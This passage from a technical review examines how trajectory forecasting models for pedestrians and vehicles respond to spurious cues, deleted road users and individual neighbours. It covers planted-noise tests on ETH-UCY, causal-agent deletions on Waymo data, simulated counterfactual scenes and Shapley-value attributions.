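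A larger λ is also not always better in the rerun. The forecaster with λ = 5 has the lowest error of the three at α = 32, but at α = 64 its error is 1.56 m, compared with 1.27 m for λ = 3. The table gives no spread between runs, so this difference may be partly chance. None of the three weights removes the dependence entirely. Even with λ = 3, the ADE grows by 40 per cent between α = 8 and α = 64.

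### The constant error of GCRL

GCRL encodes the past track into two sets of hidden variables, one for features common to all places and one for features specific to a place. It learns to reconstruct the past track from these variables and to predict the future track. Its error is the same to two decimal places at every tested α. The published version of *Generative Causal Representation Learning for Out-of-Distribution Motion Forecasting* extends the test to all five places. The error at each place stays constant as α changes, and ranges across places from 0.31 m at Zara2 to 0.97 m at ETH.

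Shirahmad Gale Bagi and colleagues attribute this to the reconstruction step, which they think removes the noise by recovering uncorrupted inputs. That explanation does not fit the setup well, because the planted reading never corrupts the coordinates. A simpler possibility is that GCRL does not use σ. Alternatively, its response to σ may level off before α = 8. Results for α between 1 and 8 would help distinguish these two possibilities.

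A constant error does not require a causal model. The error of a constant-velocity forecast would also be constant, since the forecast does not receive σ, but neither comparison includes this baseline. GCRL's stability also comes with a higher error at α = 8, 21 per cent above that of ordinary training.

### Whether the forecast comes to a standstill

Neither paper compares the errors at high α with those of a forecast that never leaves the starting point. For a person walking straight at v metres per second, that forecast is off by 0.4v metres after the first step and 4.8v metres after the twelfth. Its ADE, the average error over the twelve steps, is 2.6v metres, and its FDE, the error at the last step, is 4.8v metres.

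At α = 64, ordinary training has an ADE of 2.68 m and an FDE of 4.48 m in the rerun. A forecast that everyone stands still would have these errors if people actually walked at about 1.03 m/s (from the ADE) or 0.93 m/s (from the FDE). The ADE of about 3.0 m that Liu and colleagues found corresponds to 1.15 m/s. All three speeds are plausible averages for a scene in which some people stroll or stop.

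If everyone instead walked straight at 1.25 m/s, the standing forecast would have an ADE of 3.25 m and an FDE of 6 m. The rerun's errors would then match those of paths that head in the right direction but cover only about a fifth of the true distance. Either way, the errors are consistent with predicted paths that are far too short across the whole test scene, not just in the case that Liu and colleagues drew. Paths that ran too far could produce errors of any size, so they would not explain why the error levels off where it does. These errors are averages, however, so some paths may stop while others bend.

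The error grows by only 0.04 m between α = 32 and α = 64. This levelling off also narrows the possible reasons why paths shrink, because it rules out a forecast that changes linearly with the cue, as in the earlier noise example. It fits both the drift towards a constant that Kang and colleagues found and a network that follows the cue until its internal units reach their limits, as the units of an LSTM do when an input becomes very large.

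Testing values of α below 1 could help distinguish between these two explanations. If the network associates a high reading with a short path, an unusually low reading should make the predicted path too long. If its forecasts instead drift towards no movement, the path would be too short at both extremes. Liu and colleagues started their tests at α = 1, the bottom of the training range.

### The printed formula includes future motion

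The forecaster observes positions 1 to 8 and predicts positions 9 to 20. The reading at step 1 compares the movement between positions 1 and 2 with the movement between positions 9 and 10. The reading at step 8 depends on positions 16 and 17. All eight readings therefore contain information about the path that the forecaster must predict.

The observed track is too short for an eight-step comparison. Its eight positions give only seven movements, and the first and last movements are six steps apart. Both papers print the same formula, with a value of eight. The instructions for the released code, *Robustness of motion forecasting models under spurious shifts*, refer to scripts that add the cue but do not give its formula. The data-loading code could differ from the papers, so what follows applies to the formula as printed.

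The leak is large enough to reveal a stop before it happens. Suppose a pedestrian is walking steadily at 0.5 m per step and will stop just after the last observation. At α = 4, the reading is 5, but it would be 4 if the pedestrian were going to keep walking. The reading does not give the direction of a change in velocity, so it cannot distinguish a left turn from a right one.

The forecaster does not need to know α separately. For people walking at this speed, σ lies between α and 2α, so the ranges for the training values α = 1, 2, 4 and 8 are 1–2, 2–4, 4–8 and 8–16. These ranges meet only at their ends, so σ alone is almost enough to work out both α and γ. A network could learn one curved rule that is right in all four training places. At α = 16, the readings start where the training range ends, so the network has no training data to fit the rule there. This would explain why the error jumps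 at the first doubling.

It also weakens the theoretical case for the invariance penalty in this experiment. If one rule is optimal in every training place, all the gradients are zero and so is the penalty, even though the rule uses σ. The penalty clearly helped, perhaps because a real network finds only an approximate rule, for which the gradients still differ between places. But the result does not show that the penalty works by the mechanism that motivated it.

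Because σ has a different range in each place, a network might also use it to identify the place, such as Zara1 or Univ, and infer how people usually walk there. The experiment does not distinguish this use of σ from use of its link with curvature.

Despite the leak, the experiment shows that the forecaster depends on the reading, because the predicted path shrinks when the reading changes and the coordinates stay the same. This dependence is harmful when the scale changes. Under the definition Liu and colleagues use, an effect of the future path still counts as a spurious feature because it does not cause the path.

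The lesson for real sensors changes. Measurement noise in a crowd can go with swerving at the same moment, but no sensor's noise depends on a turn that someone will make three seconds later. A model therefore gains more from relying on the planted cue than it would from relying on real noise. The rerun is consistent with this, since at α = 8 ordinary training is more accurate than every method designed to suppress the cue. A fairer comparison would include STGAT trained on the coordinates alone, but neither paper reports that result for the ETH test.

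The finding is stronger if the released code computes the cue from past positions only, because the network would then have learned to depend on an input that adds almost no information to the coordinates, as in the footpath example. Recomputing γ from the observed steps alone and repeating the test would show which conclusion is right.

### Other limits of the experiment

The setup has one artificial cue that follows an exact formula. Real cues are less regular, so a network would gain less from them and might rely on them less. The reading is also large compared with the coordinates' movement, since a step is about 0.5 m long while σ is at least 1 and can reach 16 in training. As in the footpath example, rescaling the inputs before training might reduce the failure, but a sensor change would still move the reading outside its usual range.

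The planted-noise test uses one network and one held-out place. Its dataset, ETH-UCY, is small, with 1,536 pedestrians, and the tracks contain no vehicles, traffic lights or lanes. The network also predicts only one path per person. A forecaster that predicts several paths might keep a full-length one but lower its likelihood, or it might shorten all of them. These outcomes would affect a planner very differently, and the test cannot show which is more common.

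### Later studies with real noise and real scenes

Newer studies address some of these limits by varying the design. *NATRA* (2025) adds random noise to the observed positions in ETH-UCY and a set of drone recordings. All four forecasters tested lost accuracy. This failure differs from the one caused by a planted cue, because noisy positions contain less information about where someone is going, so even a forecaster that used only causal cues would get worse.

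*Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking* (2026) deliberately gives its forecaster something like the planted input, an estimate of uncertainty alongside each observed position. Training uses simulated errors that persist from one step to the next, as a tracker's errors tend to, and a second network that acts as a teacher. The tests use three recent forecasters and surveillance recordings from Oxford Town Centre and VIRAT.

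Supplying this information makes sense because a forecaster should trust an uncertain position less than a precise one. But a real tracker's uncertainty also rises in crowds, so the input can contain the correlation that Liu and colleagues had in mind. Their test would apply directly here, by keeping the positions fixed, doubling the reported uncertainty and measuring how much the length of the predicted path changes.

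Outside this experiment, the evidence for the invariance penalty is less encouraging. *From Invariant Representations to Invariant Data* (Bai, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reports that methods of this type typically do worse than ordinary training, and proposes using matched pairs of examples instead. Two copies of one track with different noise readings would be a natural pair. The released code for the α experiment now also includes variance risk extrapolation, which penalises differences between the environments' errors instead of their gradients, but its published results table covers only the original three methods.

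Navarro and colleagues sort about 45,000 Waymo scenes by a chosen property and hold out the most extreme 15 per cent for testing, without using artificial inputs. In one test, the property is the number of road users that human annotators judged irrelevant to the ego vehicle. The researchers train on scenes with fewer irrelevant road users, then remove such road users from the held-out scenes. The mean minADE across five forecasters is 24 per cent higher on the held-out scenes than on the validation scenes, compared with a difference of 0.4 per cent for a random split.

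Part of that increase must come from the held-out scenes being somewhat harder. One of the five forecasters receives neither the map nor any other road user, so removing road users cannot affect it, yet its minADE still rises by 6 per cent. The rise is between 23 and 35 per cent for the four forecasters that do receive other road users, so they probably do depend on them. Comparing each scene with an altered copy of itself would avoid this uncertainty.

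## Deleting road users from recorded and simulated scenes

Researchers can make an altered copy of a recorded scene by deleting some road users from the forecaster's input and leaving everything else unchanged. If the deleted road users had no influence on the target agent, its true path stays the same, and the forecast should too. Researchers cannot easily tell which road users had no influence, because they cannot rerun the real scene with some of them removed.

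Two studies disagree about how much forecasts change when irrelevant road users are deleted. For *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) had people label the relevant road users in Waymo recordings. Deleting everyone else changed the forecasts considerably. For *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, Liu, Rahimi and colleagues (2023) simulated walkers so that they could rerun a scene with one person missing. They found that forecasting models react little to irrelevant neighbours and too weakly to relevant ones. Rahimi is the first author of the paper's 2025 conference version.

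### How people labelled the scenes

The labels cover the validation split of the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. They describe influence on the ego vehicle only, because the cameras and laser scanners record the street from its position. The ego vehicle is therefore the target agent in this test.

Labellers watched 20-second segments and marked as causal every car, cyclist or pedestrian whose presence would affect a human driver in any way. If unsure, they were to mark the road user as causal. A forecasting example lasts only about nine seconds, so some road users count as causal because of something that happened outside those nine seconds.

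Five people labelled each scene, and Roelofs and colleagues counted an agent as causal if any of the five had chosen it. This makes the test less likely to delete an agent that matters. All five labellers agreed on most of the causal agents, but 24 per cent of them were chosen by only one labeller, so people judge influence differently.

Even with this generous rule, only 13 per cent of agents in a scene are causal on average. Causal agents average 28 m from the ego vehicle, compared with 49 m for all agents. Cyclists are the most likely to be causal, followed by vehicles and then pedestrians. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that this is because cyclists share the road with the ego vehicle, while many vehicles are parked and many pedestrians are on the pavement.

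The labellers did not have to mark road users that affected the ego vehicle only indirectly. If the ego vehicle is behind a queue of five cars, the front car's braking may eventually make the ego vehicle brake too, but the labellers only had to mark the car directly ahead. This omission later became one of the main objections to the test.

### The four deletions

To delete an agent, Roelofs and colleagues marked its data as invalid at every time step, after checking that each forecaster ignores invalid data. They made four altered copies of the dataset:

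- one without any non-causal agents
- one without a random selection of non-causal agents, equal in number to the scene's causal agents
- one without stationary agents, meaning those that moved less than 0.1 m
- one without the causal agents

Deleting only as many non-causal agents as there are causal ones serves as a control, because a typical scene has far more non-causal agents and deleting them all changes the input much more than deleting the causal ones does. Deleting stationary agents needs no human labels, but it can remove agents that matter, such as a stopped car in the lane ahead.

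Causal deletion, which removes road users that influenced the recorded path, tests whether forecasters respond to other road users at all. Its errors are harder to interpret because the recorded path may no longer be the right answer. If a car stopped for a pedestrian who has been deleted from the input, a sensible forecast would have the car drive on, and the score would count this as an error.

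### Why an ordinary average hides the effect

Deleting non-causal agents often makes a forecast more accurate. It improved minADE in 43.0 per cent of scenes for MultiPath++, one of the forecasters tested. Improvements and deteriorations cancel when averaged, so the average minADE can change little even if the forecasts change a lot.

Suppose four scenes each have a minADE of 0.4 m, and after the deletion they have 0.7, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3 m. The average is still 0.4 m, although every forecast has changed. Roelofs and colleagues therefore average the size of the change in each scene and ignore its sign:

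Abs(Δ) = (1/n) Σ |minADE after deletion − minADE before deletion|,

where the sum runs over n scenes. In the example, Abs(Δ) is (0.3 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1)/4 = 0.2 m. Dividing by the original minADE gives a relative change of 50 per cent.

A poor forecaster can also have a low Abs(Δ). A constant-velocity forecast has an Abs(Δ) of zero because it ignores all other road users. *Curb Your Attention* (2024), which proposes a forecaster that filters out irrelevant neighbours, warns that a model with no social awareness would get a perfect robustness score. Abs(Δ) is informative only alongside the forecaster's accuracy and its response to road users that matter.

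### Results by model

Roelofs and colleagues tested three forecasters: MultiPath++, SceneTransformer and Wayformer. They trained each to predict only the ego vehicle, and also trained versions of MultiPath++ and SceneTransformer to predict all agents. One of these, a version of SceneTransformer, predicts the agents' paths jointly, while the others predict each agent separately. The table shows the results of deleting all non-causal agents. Errors are in metres, averaged over horizons of three, five and eight seconds, and each model proposes six paths.

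| Model | minADE before | minADE after | Change in the average | Abs(Δ) | Abs(Δ) relative to minADE before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.376 | 0.395 | +5% | 0.141 | 37.5% |
| SceneTransformer | 0.250 | 0.265 | +6% | 0.067 | 26.8% |
| Wayformer | 0.393 | 0.406 | +3% | 0.101 | 25.7% |
| MultiPath++, all agents | 0.900 | 0.945 | +5% | 0.226 | 25.1% |
| SceneTransformer, all agents, joint | 0.493 | 0.504 | +2% | 0.170 | 34.5% |
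| SceneTransformer, all agents, separate | 0.305 | 0.328 | +8% | 0.081 | 26.6% |

The average error rose by only 2 to 8 per cent, so the relative changes of 25 to 38 per cent do not mean that the forecasts became that much worse. The difference is clearest for the joint SceneTransformer, whose average error stayed almost the same even though its error in a typical scene changed by about a third.

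The MultiPath++ figures also give the size of a typical improvement. The average rose by 0.019 m and Abs(Δ) is 0.141 m, so deteriorations account for 0.080 m of Abs(Δ) and improvements for 0.061 m. If 43 per cent of scenes improved and the other 57 per cent got worse, the average size of the change was about 0.14 m in both groups. Deleting irrelevant road users therefore helped somewhat less often than it hurt, but by about the same amount.

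Other scores changed little. The share of scenes in which none of the six predicted paths came close enough to the true one rose from 6.4 to 6.7 per cent for MultiPath++. Mean average precision, which also takes the paths' likelihoods into account, fell by 1 to 9 per cent across the six versions.

The next table compares the four deletions. The Abs(Δ) values are averages over all six versions, and the last two columns are for MultiPath++ trained on the ego vehicle.

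| Deleted agents | Abs(Δ), six versions | Scenes that improved | Change in average minADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| All causal | 0.145 m | 42.7% | +13% |
| All non-causal | 0.131 m | 43.0% | +5% |
| Non-causal, equal number | 0.051 m | 49.6% | +0.5% |
| Stationary | 0.089 m | 51.0% | +3% |

Deleting all the causal agents changes the forecasts only slightly more than deleting all the non-causal ones. But deleting causal agents has nearly three times the effect of deleting the same number of non-causal agents, so the models distinguish between the two groups to some extent. Deleting a random handful of non-causal agents still changes the forecasts by 8 to 16 per cent of the original minADE.

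### Large changes and a lost right turn

In most scenes minADE changes by no more than 0.1 m. A long tail of scenes, in which it changes by more than 1 m and sometimes by as much as 8 m, accounts for much of the averages above. These scenes matter most for a planner because missing a manoeuvre in even one scene out of many could cause a crash, whereas a shift of a few centimetres in every forecast would be harmless.

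In one such scene, a car is about to turn right. At least one of SceneTransformer's six predicted paths follows the turn when every road user is present, but none does after the non-causal agents are deleted. The ego vehicle's track, the map and the causal agents are unchanged, so the forecaster must have used the non-causal agents to predict the turn.

Roelofs and colleagues looked through the scenes with the largest changes and found two other kinds of failure. In one scene, some of MultiPath++'s paths turned right in the middle of a straight road. In another, its most likely path slowed down for no reason after the deletion made the road emptier. This slowdown resembles path shrinkage, except that the path became shorter when vehicles were removed, not when parked cars were present as in the parked-car example.

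In another scene, SceneTransformer predicted the car's correct path, straight ahead, only after a non-causal agent in front of the car and some other agents were deleted. That non-causal agent may have caused the original error. After the deletion, another of the model's predicted paths made an implausibly wide right turn.

### Measuring the change without the true path

The recorded path is only one of several reasonable ways to drive, so a forecast can change without becoming worse. Roelofs and colleagues therefore added a measure that compares the two sets of predictions. They lay a grid of 0.5 m squares over the scene and mark the squares that the six predicted paths cross, once before the deletion and once after it. The overlap is the number of squares that both sets cross, divided by the number that at least one set crosses. It is 1 when both sets cross the same squares and 0 when they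 share none.

For example, a straight path of 40 m crosses 80 squares. If it shrinks to 20 m, it crosses 40 of them, and the overlap is 40/80 = 0.5. With six paths, though, another one may run the full 40 m along the same lane and completely hide the change. The measure also ignores speeds and likelihoods, so it would miss a drop in the likelihood of a right turn from 90 to 5 per cent. It is best at detecting a path that disappears or goes somewhere new.

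By this measure, too, forecasts from the three models trained on the ego vehicle changed least when the researchers deleted an equal number of non-causal agents, and much more when they deleted all the non-causal or all the causal agents. The effect therefore does not come only from comparing forecasts with a single recorded path.

Another measure is the distance between the two most similar predicted paths, one from before the deletion and one from after. For Wayformer this is only 0.014 m after the non-causal deletion and 0.016 m after the causal one. Roelofs and colleagues note that Wayformer is less sensitive to deletions in general, so its apparent robustness may partly mean that it makes less use of information about other road users.

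### Four possible explanations

Roelofs and colleagues offer four explanations, which can all be true at once.

**Overfitting.** A forecaster may have learned coincidences in its training data, such as the number of parked cars in a distant car park. One version of MultiPath++ was trained for a million steps, although its validation error started to rise after 210,000. This overtrained version was more sensitive to the deletion and produced the needless slowdown described above. More training data reduced the sensitivity. Abs(Δ) was 0.448 m with a tenth of the data and 0.226 m with all of it, while the relative change fell from 37 to 25 per cent. This is the most direct evidence for a spurious cue, although a larger dataset also contains more quiet streets, which may account for some of the improvement.

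Deleting 87 per cent of the road users can leave a scene unlike anything in the training data. All the models became more sensitive as the deleted share grew. Kang and colleagues found that networks drift towards a constant output on unfamiliar inputs, which could produce a similar pattern without any spurious cue. Training with randomly deleted road users reduced the sensitivity, but this is consistent with both spurious cues and unfamiliarity, since it makes irrelevant road users less useful for prediction and empty scenes more familiar.

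**Using other road users in place of the map.** Other vehicles show where it is possible to drive, so a forecaster may infer the lanes from them even though it also receives a detailed map. The turn in the middle of a straight road and the overly wide turn both fit this explanation. This resembles the footpath example, in which two inputs contain the same information and the model learns to rely on both. The evidence is a few examples picked for their large errors, so it does not show how common this is.

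The forecasters learn from the data which manoeuvres their six paths should cover, and a possible turn may get no path. Because minADE counts only the best path, a forecaster can do well by using several paths for the same manoeuvre at different speeds. A small change in the input may then replace the only right-turn path with another that goes straight on. This explains how a turn can vanish, which the simple single-output models could not explain, but it does not explain why an irrelevant vehicle affects the choice of paths.

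Forecasts usually changed less when the nearest deleted agent was far away, and Wayformer was the most stable in those cases. Forecasts from the SceneTransformer versions changed more when the deleted agents were distant. Roelofs and colleagues suspect this is because SceneTransformer uses one coordinate system for the whole scene, which gives distant agents large coordinates. An input can have too much influence simply because it is large, as with the loud cue in the footpath example.

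### The objection to the labels and the test

Rahimi and colleagues argue that the test greatly exaggerates the problem, for two reasons. The first is that the labels miss indirect influence. A cyclist may make a bus slow down, which may then make the ego vehicle slow down. In the queue of five cars, if each driver reacts one second after the car ahead brakes, the ego vehicle will brake five seconds after the front car does, within an eight-second forecast. The front car is a real cause of the future path, but a labeller who followed the instructions could have left it out.

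They also object that the labellers judged road users one at a time, whereas the test deletes them all together. Suppose two pedestrians stand side by side in the lane. Removing either one changes nothing, because the car must still stop for the other, but removing both lets the car continue. In the EPFL group's simulations, the ego agent often changed its path when two or more neighbours were removed together, even though removing any one of them alone had no effect.

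If either problem occurs, the deletion changes what the car would have done. The test still compares the new forecast with the recorded path, so a forecaster that responded correctly would appear unstable.

Roelofs and colleagues gave the example of two pedestrians as one reason to use human labellers instead of automatic methods that delete one road user at a time. Their written instructions still defined a road user as non-causal if the driver would behave the same with or without it. Read literally, this makes neither pedestrian causal, because the driver would still respond to the other one. In practice, most labellers would probably mark both, and a road user counted as causal if even one of the five labellers marked it.

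Rahimi, Luan and colleagues have softened their wording since their 2023 abstract, in which they "cast doubt on" the test's notion of robustness. In the abstract of *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* for the CVPR computer-vision conference in June 2025, they wrote that they "revisit" it.

### Simulated pairs of scenes

A simulator avoids the need for labels because it can run the same scene with and without a given person. Rahimi and colleagues used ORCA, a set of rules under which walkers head for their goals and share the work of avoiding collisions. Each walker could see only nearby people within a 210-degree field of view. The researchers also made some walkers follow others, so that crowded scenes would include people with little or no direct influence.

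The true causal effect of person i is

E_i = average distance between the ego agent's path with i present and its path with i absent.

Person i is non-causal if E_i is below 0.02 and causal if it is above 0.1. A causal person is a direct cause if they are visible to the ego agent at some point. Otherwise they are an indirect cause, and their influence must pass through somebody else.

The forecaster makes one prediction with person i and one without. The average distance between the two predicted paths is its estimate of person i's effect. The average causal error is the mean absolute difference between the estimated and true effects. If removing someone shifts the ego agent's actual path by 0.5 but shifts the forecast by only 0.1, the causal error is 0.4. For someone with no influence, any shift in the forecast counts as error.

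The 2023 version of the paper reports these results for five forecasters trained on the simulated scenes. All values are distances in the simulation.

| Model | ADE | Causal error, non-causal agents | Causal error, direct causes | Causal error, indirect causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-LSTM | 0.329 | 0.027 | 0.532 | 0.614 |
| S-LSTM | 0.314 | 0.031 | 0.463 | 0.523 |
| Trajectron++ | 0.312 | 0.024 | 0.479 | 0.568 |
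| STGCNN | 0.307 | 0.049 | 0.330 | 0.354 |
| AutoBots | 0.255 | 0.045 | 0.595 | 0.616 |

The errors for direct causes are 7 to 20 times as large as those for non-causal agents. AutoBots predicts paths most accurately but has the largest causal errors for both kinds of cause, so a low ADE does not imply that a forecaster has learned who influences whom.

Rahimi and colleagues compared the effects that AutoBots estimated with the true ones, because causal error alone does not show whether a forecaster reacts too much or too little. They found that AutoBots underestimates the effects, most severely for indirect causes. They conclude that the main weakness of current forecasters is failing to detect real influence, and that overreaction to irrelevant neighbours is a much smaller problem.

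The gap between the columns partly reflects how they are defined. A forecaster that ignored all other agents would have an error below 0.02 for non-causal agents, because their true effect is below 0.02. For causal agents, its error would equal their average true effect, which is at least 0.1. It would therefore show the same contrast, even though deleting irrelevant people would never change its predictions and it would not model interaction at all. The comparison with true effects is better evidence of underestimation than the size of the gap.

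### How far the two results conflict

The simulation is a weak test of how irrelevant road users affect forecasts. A scene in the main dataset has about 13 people, of whom an average of 1.3, or about 10 per cent, are non-causal, compared with 87 per cent of the agents in a Waymo scene. Rahimi and colleagues removed one person at a time, so they did not measure how forecasts change when dozens of irrelevant agents are removed together. They also built denser test scenes, with about 9.5 non-causal people out of 30, but used them to evaluate their own training method.

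The simulated world also lacks most of the coincidences from which a forecaster trained on city streets could pick up spurious cues. Its walkers move in an open area, with no lanes and no rows of parked cars that coincide with slow traffic. The ORCA rules describe real people poorly. On the ETH-UCY pedestrian tracks, ORCA has an average ADE of 1.28 m, compared with 0.51 m for AutoBots. Rahimi and colleagues acknowledge that the restricted field of view may produce unnatural paths.

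Even so, the non-causal errors are not negligible. They come from removing a single person and amount to 8 to 18 per cent of the forecasters' ADE. Deleting a random handful of non-causal agents in the Waymo test changed minADE by 8 to 16 per cent. The first range describes how far the predicted path moved and the second how much its error changed, so the two are not directly equivalent, but they do not support a sharp contrast between robustness in simulation and fragility on recorded data.

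The objection about indirect influence is sound, but it applies to only some recorded scenes. When Roelofs and colleagues delete a cyclist, everyone else's recorded tracks remain. If the bus has already slowed for the cyclist, the forecaster's input still shows it slowing. The deletion removes useful information only if the cyclist has not yet affected the remaining vehicles. In the simulation, by contrast, the other walkers respond to the person's absence.

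Joint influence is harder to rule out, but the Waymo results give some reason to doubt that it is the main cause. Deleting all the non-causal agents removes nearly seven times as many agents as the equal-number deletion, yet Abs(Δ) is only 2.6 times as large. If a group's influence grew rapidly with its size, Abs(Δ) would probably grow faster than this. Many small, unrelated disturbances would add up roughly as the square root of their number, and the square root of seven is about 2.6. Such close agreement is probably partly luck, since the ratio for individual models ranges from 2.2 to 3.3.

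Deleting stationary agents gives stronger evidence that irrelevant road users can make a model's forecasts worse. It lowered the average minADE of the separate SceneTransformer trained on all agents from 0.305 to 0.291 m, and that of the joint version from 0.493 to 0.462 m. The deletion should have raised the average error if the stationary agents were a real influence that the labellers had overlooked, or if removing them made the scene unfamiliar to the model. The simplest explanation is that these agents were skewing the forecasts. However, the same deletion raised the error of both MultiPath++ versions and of Wayformer.

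The main weakness of the 2022 test is that removing irrelevant agents also makes the scene less crowded. A forecaster that had never relied on parked cars could still do badly on a street that had lost nearly all its traffic. The equal-number deletion reduces this problem but removes only a small share of the irrelevant agents. Comparing emptied scenes with naturally quiet ones would help, because low traffic alone would not explain why a forecaster did well on quiet streets but badly on emptied ones. Moving irrelevant vehicles to other harmless positions instead of deleting them would also help, because it would keep their number constant.

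The two groups' main findings are compatible. A forecaster can respond too weakly to a cyclist who will make a bus brake and also make errors because of a hundred parked cars. The first fault may be more dangerous for a planner, because it means failing to anticipate that the bus will react to someone in its way.

### Repeats on newer models

Later papers ran the deletions on other forecasters. *Curb Your Attention* used MTR, a transformer-based forecaster. *Super Agents and Confounders* used MTR and a related model, EDA, and averaged the results over five training runs. The figures below give Abs(Δ) as a percentage of the original minADE.

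| Source | Model | Non-causal agents deleted | Causal agents deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roelofs and colleagues | Six versions of three models | 25.1–37.5% | 25.7–42.0% |
| *Curb Your Attention* | MTR, predicting only the ego vehicle | 21.5% | not given |
| *Curb Your Attention* | MTR, also predicting other agents | 19.5% | not given |
| *Super Agents and Confounders* | MTR | 12.7% | 61.7% |
| *Super Agents and Confounders* | EDA | 17.0% | 72.7% |

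The drop from about 30 to 13 per cent over four years is not evidence of progress, because MTR alone has three different values here. Two of them, 19.5 and 12.7 per cent, come from versions that were both trained on 20 per cent of the Waymo training data, so something else in the set-up must explain the gap between them. One possible cause is the choice of target agents during training, since *Super Agents and Confounders* does not state how it added the ego vehicle to them.

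The percentages also depend on the original error. SceneTransformer's 26.8 per cent in 2022 was only 0.067 m, because its original error was 0.250 m. MTR's minADE over all target agents in the 2026 paper is 0.673 m, and 12.7 per cent of that is 0.085 m, so MTR's forecasts may have changed more in metres despite the lower percentage. But if MTR's original error for the ego vehicle was closer to the 0.384 m in *Curb Your Attention*, the change would be 0.049 m, which is less than SceneTransformer's. The removal results list only percentages, so they do not show which original error applies.

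Comparing the two deletions within one model avoids this problem, because both percentages have the same denominator. In 2022, deleting the causal agents had 1.0 to 1.2 times the effect of deleting the non-causal ones. In 2026, the ratio was 4.9 for MTR and 4.3 for EDA. These two forecasters responded far more to the agents people considered relevant, though there are far fewer of them. This fits the view of Rahimi and colleagues that forecasters are already partly robust to irrelevant neighbours, although the paper's own attributions for individual agents are less favourable. The ratio cannot show whether the response to causal agents was the right size, because the recordings do not contain the path the car would have taken without them.

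Navarro and colleagues found much larger rises in average minADE on their held-out crowded scenes than the 2 to 8 per cent in the 2022 test, which compared each scene with its own altered copy. The gap may be partly due to the harder scenes and partly to the number of deletions, since the most crowded scenes have hundreds of irrelevant agents.

The collision results of Navarro and colleagues need similar care, because deleting most of a scene's road users leaves fewer agents to hit. The share of scenes in which a predicted path came within 0.25 m of another agent fell by 34 to 39 per cent for three of the four forecasters that take other road users as input, but this does not by itself show that their predictions became safer.

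## Measuring how much each input contributes

Deleting a whole group of road users shows whether a forecaster depends on the group, but not which members matter. Some may improve the forecast while others make it worse. Shapley values, a method from game theory, give each road user a separate share of the change in error.

Two studies that measured how much each input contributes reached different conclusions. Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *You Mostly Walk Alone*, found that forecasters made almost no use of the people and vehicles around the target agent. *Super Agents and Confounders* found that newer forecasters did use these neighbours, but that many of them made the forecasts worse, and that the harmful ones varied from one training run to the next.

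### How a Shapley value works

Take a scene with n neighbours, meaning road users other than the target agent. Let v(S) be the forecaster's error when its input includes only the neighbours in the set S. The Shapley value of neighbour i is

φ_i = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of neighbours in S. The second bracket is the change in error when neighbour i joins the set. The first is a weight. If the neighbours entered the scene one at a time in random order, it would be the probability that exactly those in S came before i. A negative value means that the neighbour lowers the error on average.

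Suppose a scene has two neighbours, a cyclist and a parked van.

| Neighbours in the input | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0 m |
| Cyclist | 0.6 m |
| Van | 1.1 m |
| Both | 0.9 m |

Adding the cyclist first lowers the error by 0.4 m, and adding the van then raises it by 0.3 m. Adding the van first raises the error by 0.1 m, and adding the cyclist then lowers it by 0.2 m. Averaging the two orders gives −0.3 m for the cyclist and +0.2 m for the van. These values always add up to the difference in error between having both neighbours and having none, which here is −0.1 m. A small total effect can therefore hide one neighbour that helps a lot and another that does almost as much harm.

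The method also works for the two pedestrians who stand side by side in a lane. Suppose the error is 3 m without them and 1 m with either or both. Whichever pedestrian is added first lowers the error by 2 m, and adding the other changes nothing. Each comes first in half of the possible orderings, so each has a Shapley value of −1 m.

An exact calculation needs one forecast for every possible set of neighbours. With 24 neighbours, that is about 16.8 million forecasts for a single scene. In practice, researchers add the neighbours one by one in several random orders and average the change each neighbour causes. Each order takes 25 forecasts, so a hundred orders take 2,500. The result is an estimate that becomes more precise with more orders.

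### Forecasters that ignored their neighbours

Makansi and colleagues tested Social-STGCNN, PECNet and two versions of Trajectron++. These networks represent a scene as a graph, so the researchers could remove a neighbour by cutting its link to the target agent. To measure the contribution of the target's own past, they replaced it with a stationary track. They then averaged the contribution of the most helpful neighbour in each scene over all scenes, since usually only a few neighbours affect an agent's path.

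The control was a random neighbour added from another scene or moment. This neighbour could not have influenced the target agent, so its measured contribution should be close to zero.

The target's own past contributed most on ETH-UCY, on drone recordings from Stanford's campus and on nuScenes, a set of driving recordings from Boston and Singapore. On these datasets, even the most helpful real neighbour contributed almost nothing, about as little as the random one. Removing all neighbours raised the minADE of Trajectron++ from 0.30 to 0.31 m on ETH-UCY and left it at 0.49 m on nuScenes. Harmful neighbours cancelling out helpful ones could explain why minADE barely changed, but not why the most helpful neighbour scored so low.

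The networks could learn interactions when these helped prediction. On recordings of professional basketball, real players contributed much more to the predictions than random ones. Removing the other players and the ball raised minADE by 36 per cent for Trajectron++, and by 57 per cent for a version with a separate link to each neighbour. *Who Walks With You Matters* (2024), which uses a different network, also reports the largest contribution from social interactions in a basketball example.

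A value near zero for neighbours may mean only that the forecaster failed to learn their influence on the real path, as Makansi and colleagues point out. In the pedestrian data, though, most people probably did walk undisturbed, which would also explain why constant-velocity forecasts do so well there.

These forecasters could still depend on a spurious cue in the target's own track, such as measurement jitter. This analysis could not detect that because it treats the whole track as one input.

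### Helpful and harmful neighbours in newer forecasters

*Super Agents and Confounders* applies the method to five newer networks. It measures error by negative log-likelihood, which is high when the forecaster gave the true path a low probability. It calls neighbours with a negative value, meaning they lower the error, "Super Agents" and those that raise it "Confounding Agents".

In the insertion test, the researchers start with no neighbours and add them in order, from the most helpful to the most harmful. For QEANet, a network trained on nuScenes, the error drops steeply, levels off, then climbs most of the way back. The table gives minADE in metres at the start, lowest point and end of this curve. The last column shows how much of the improvement from helpful neighbours disappears once the others are added.

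| Model and data | No neighbours | Only helpful ones | All neighbours | Improvement lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet, nuScenes, ten paths | 1.116 | 0.961 | 1.053 | 59% |
| LAformer, nuScenes, ten paths | 1.024 | 0.882 | 0.948 | 46% |
| BeTop, Waymo, two agents jointly | 1.221 | 0.912 | 0.988 | 25% |
| EDA, Waymo | 0.841 | 0.667 | 0.673 | 3% |
| MTR, Waymo | 0.893 | 0.695 | 0.700 | 3% |

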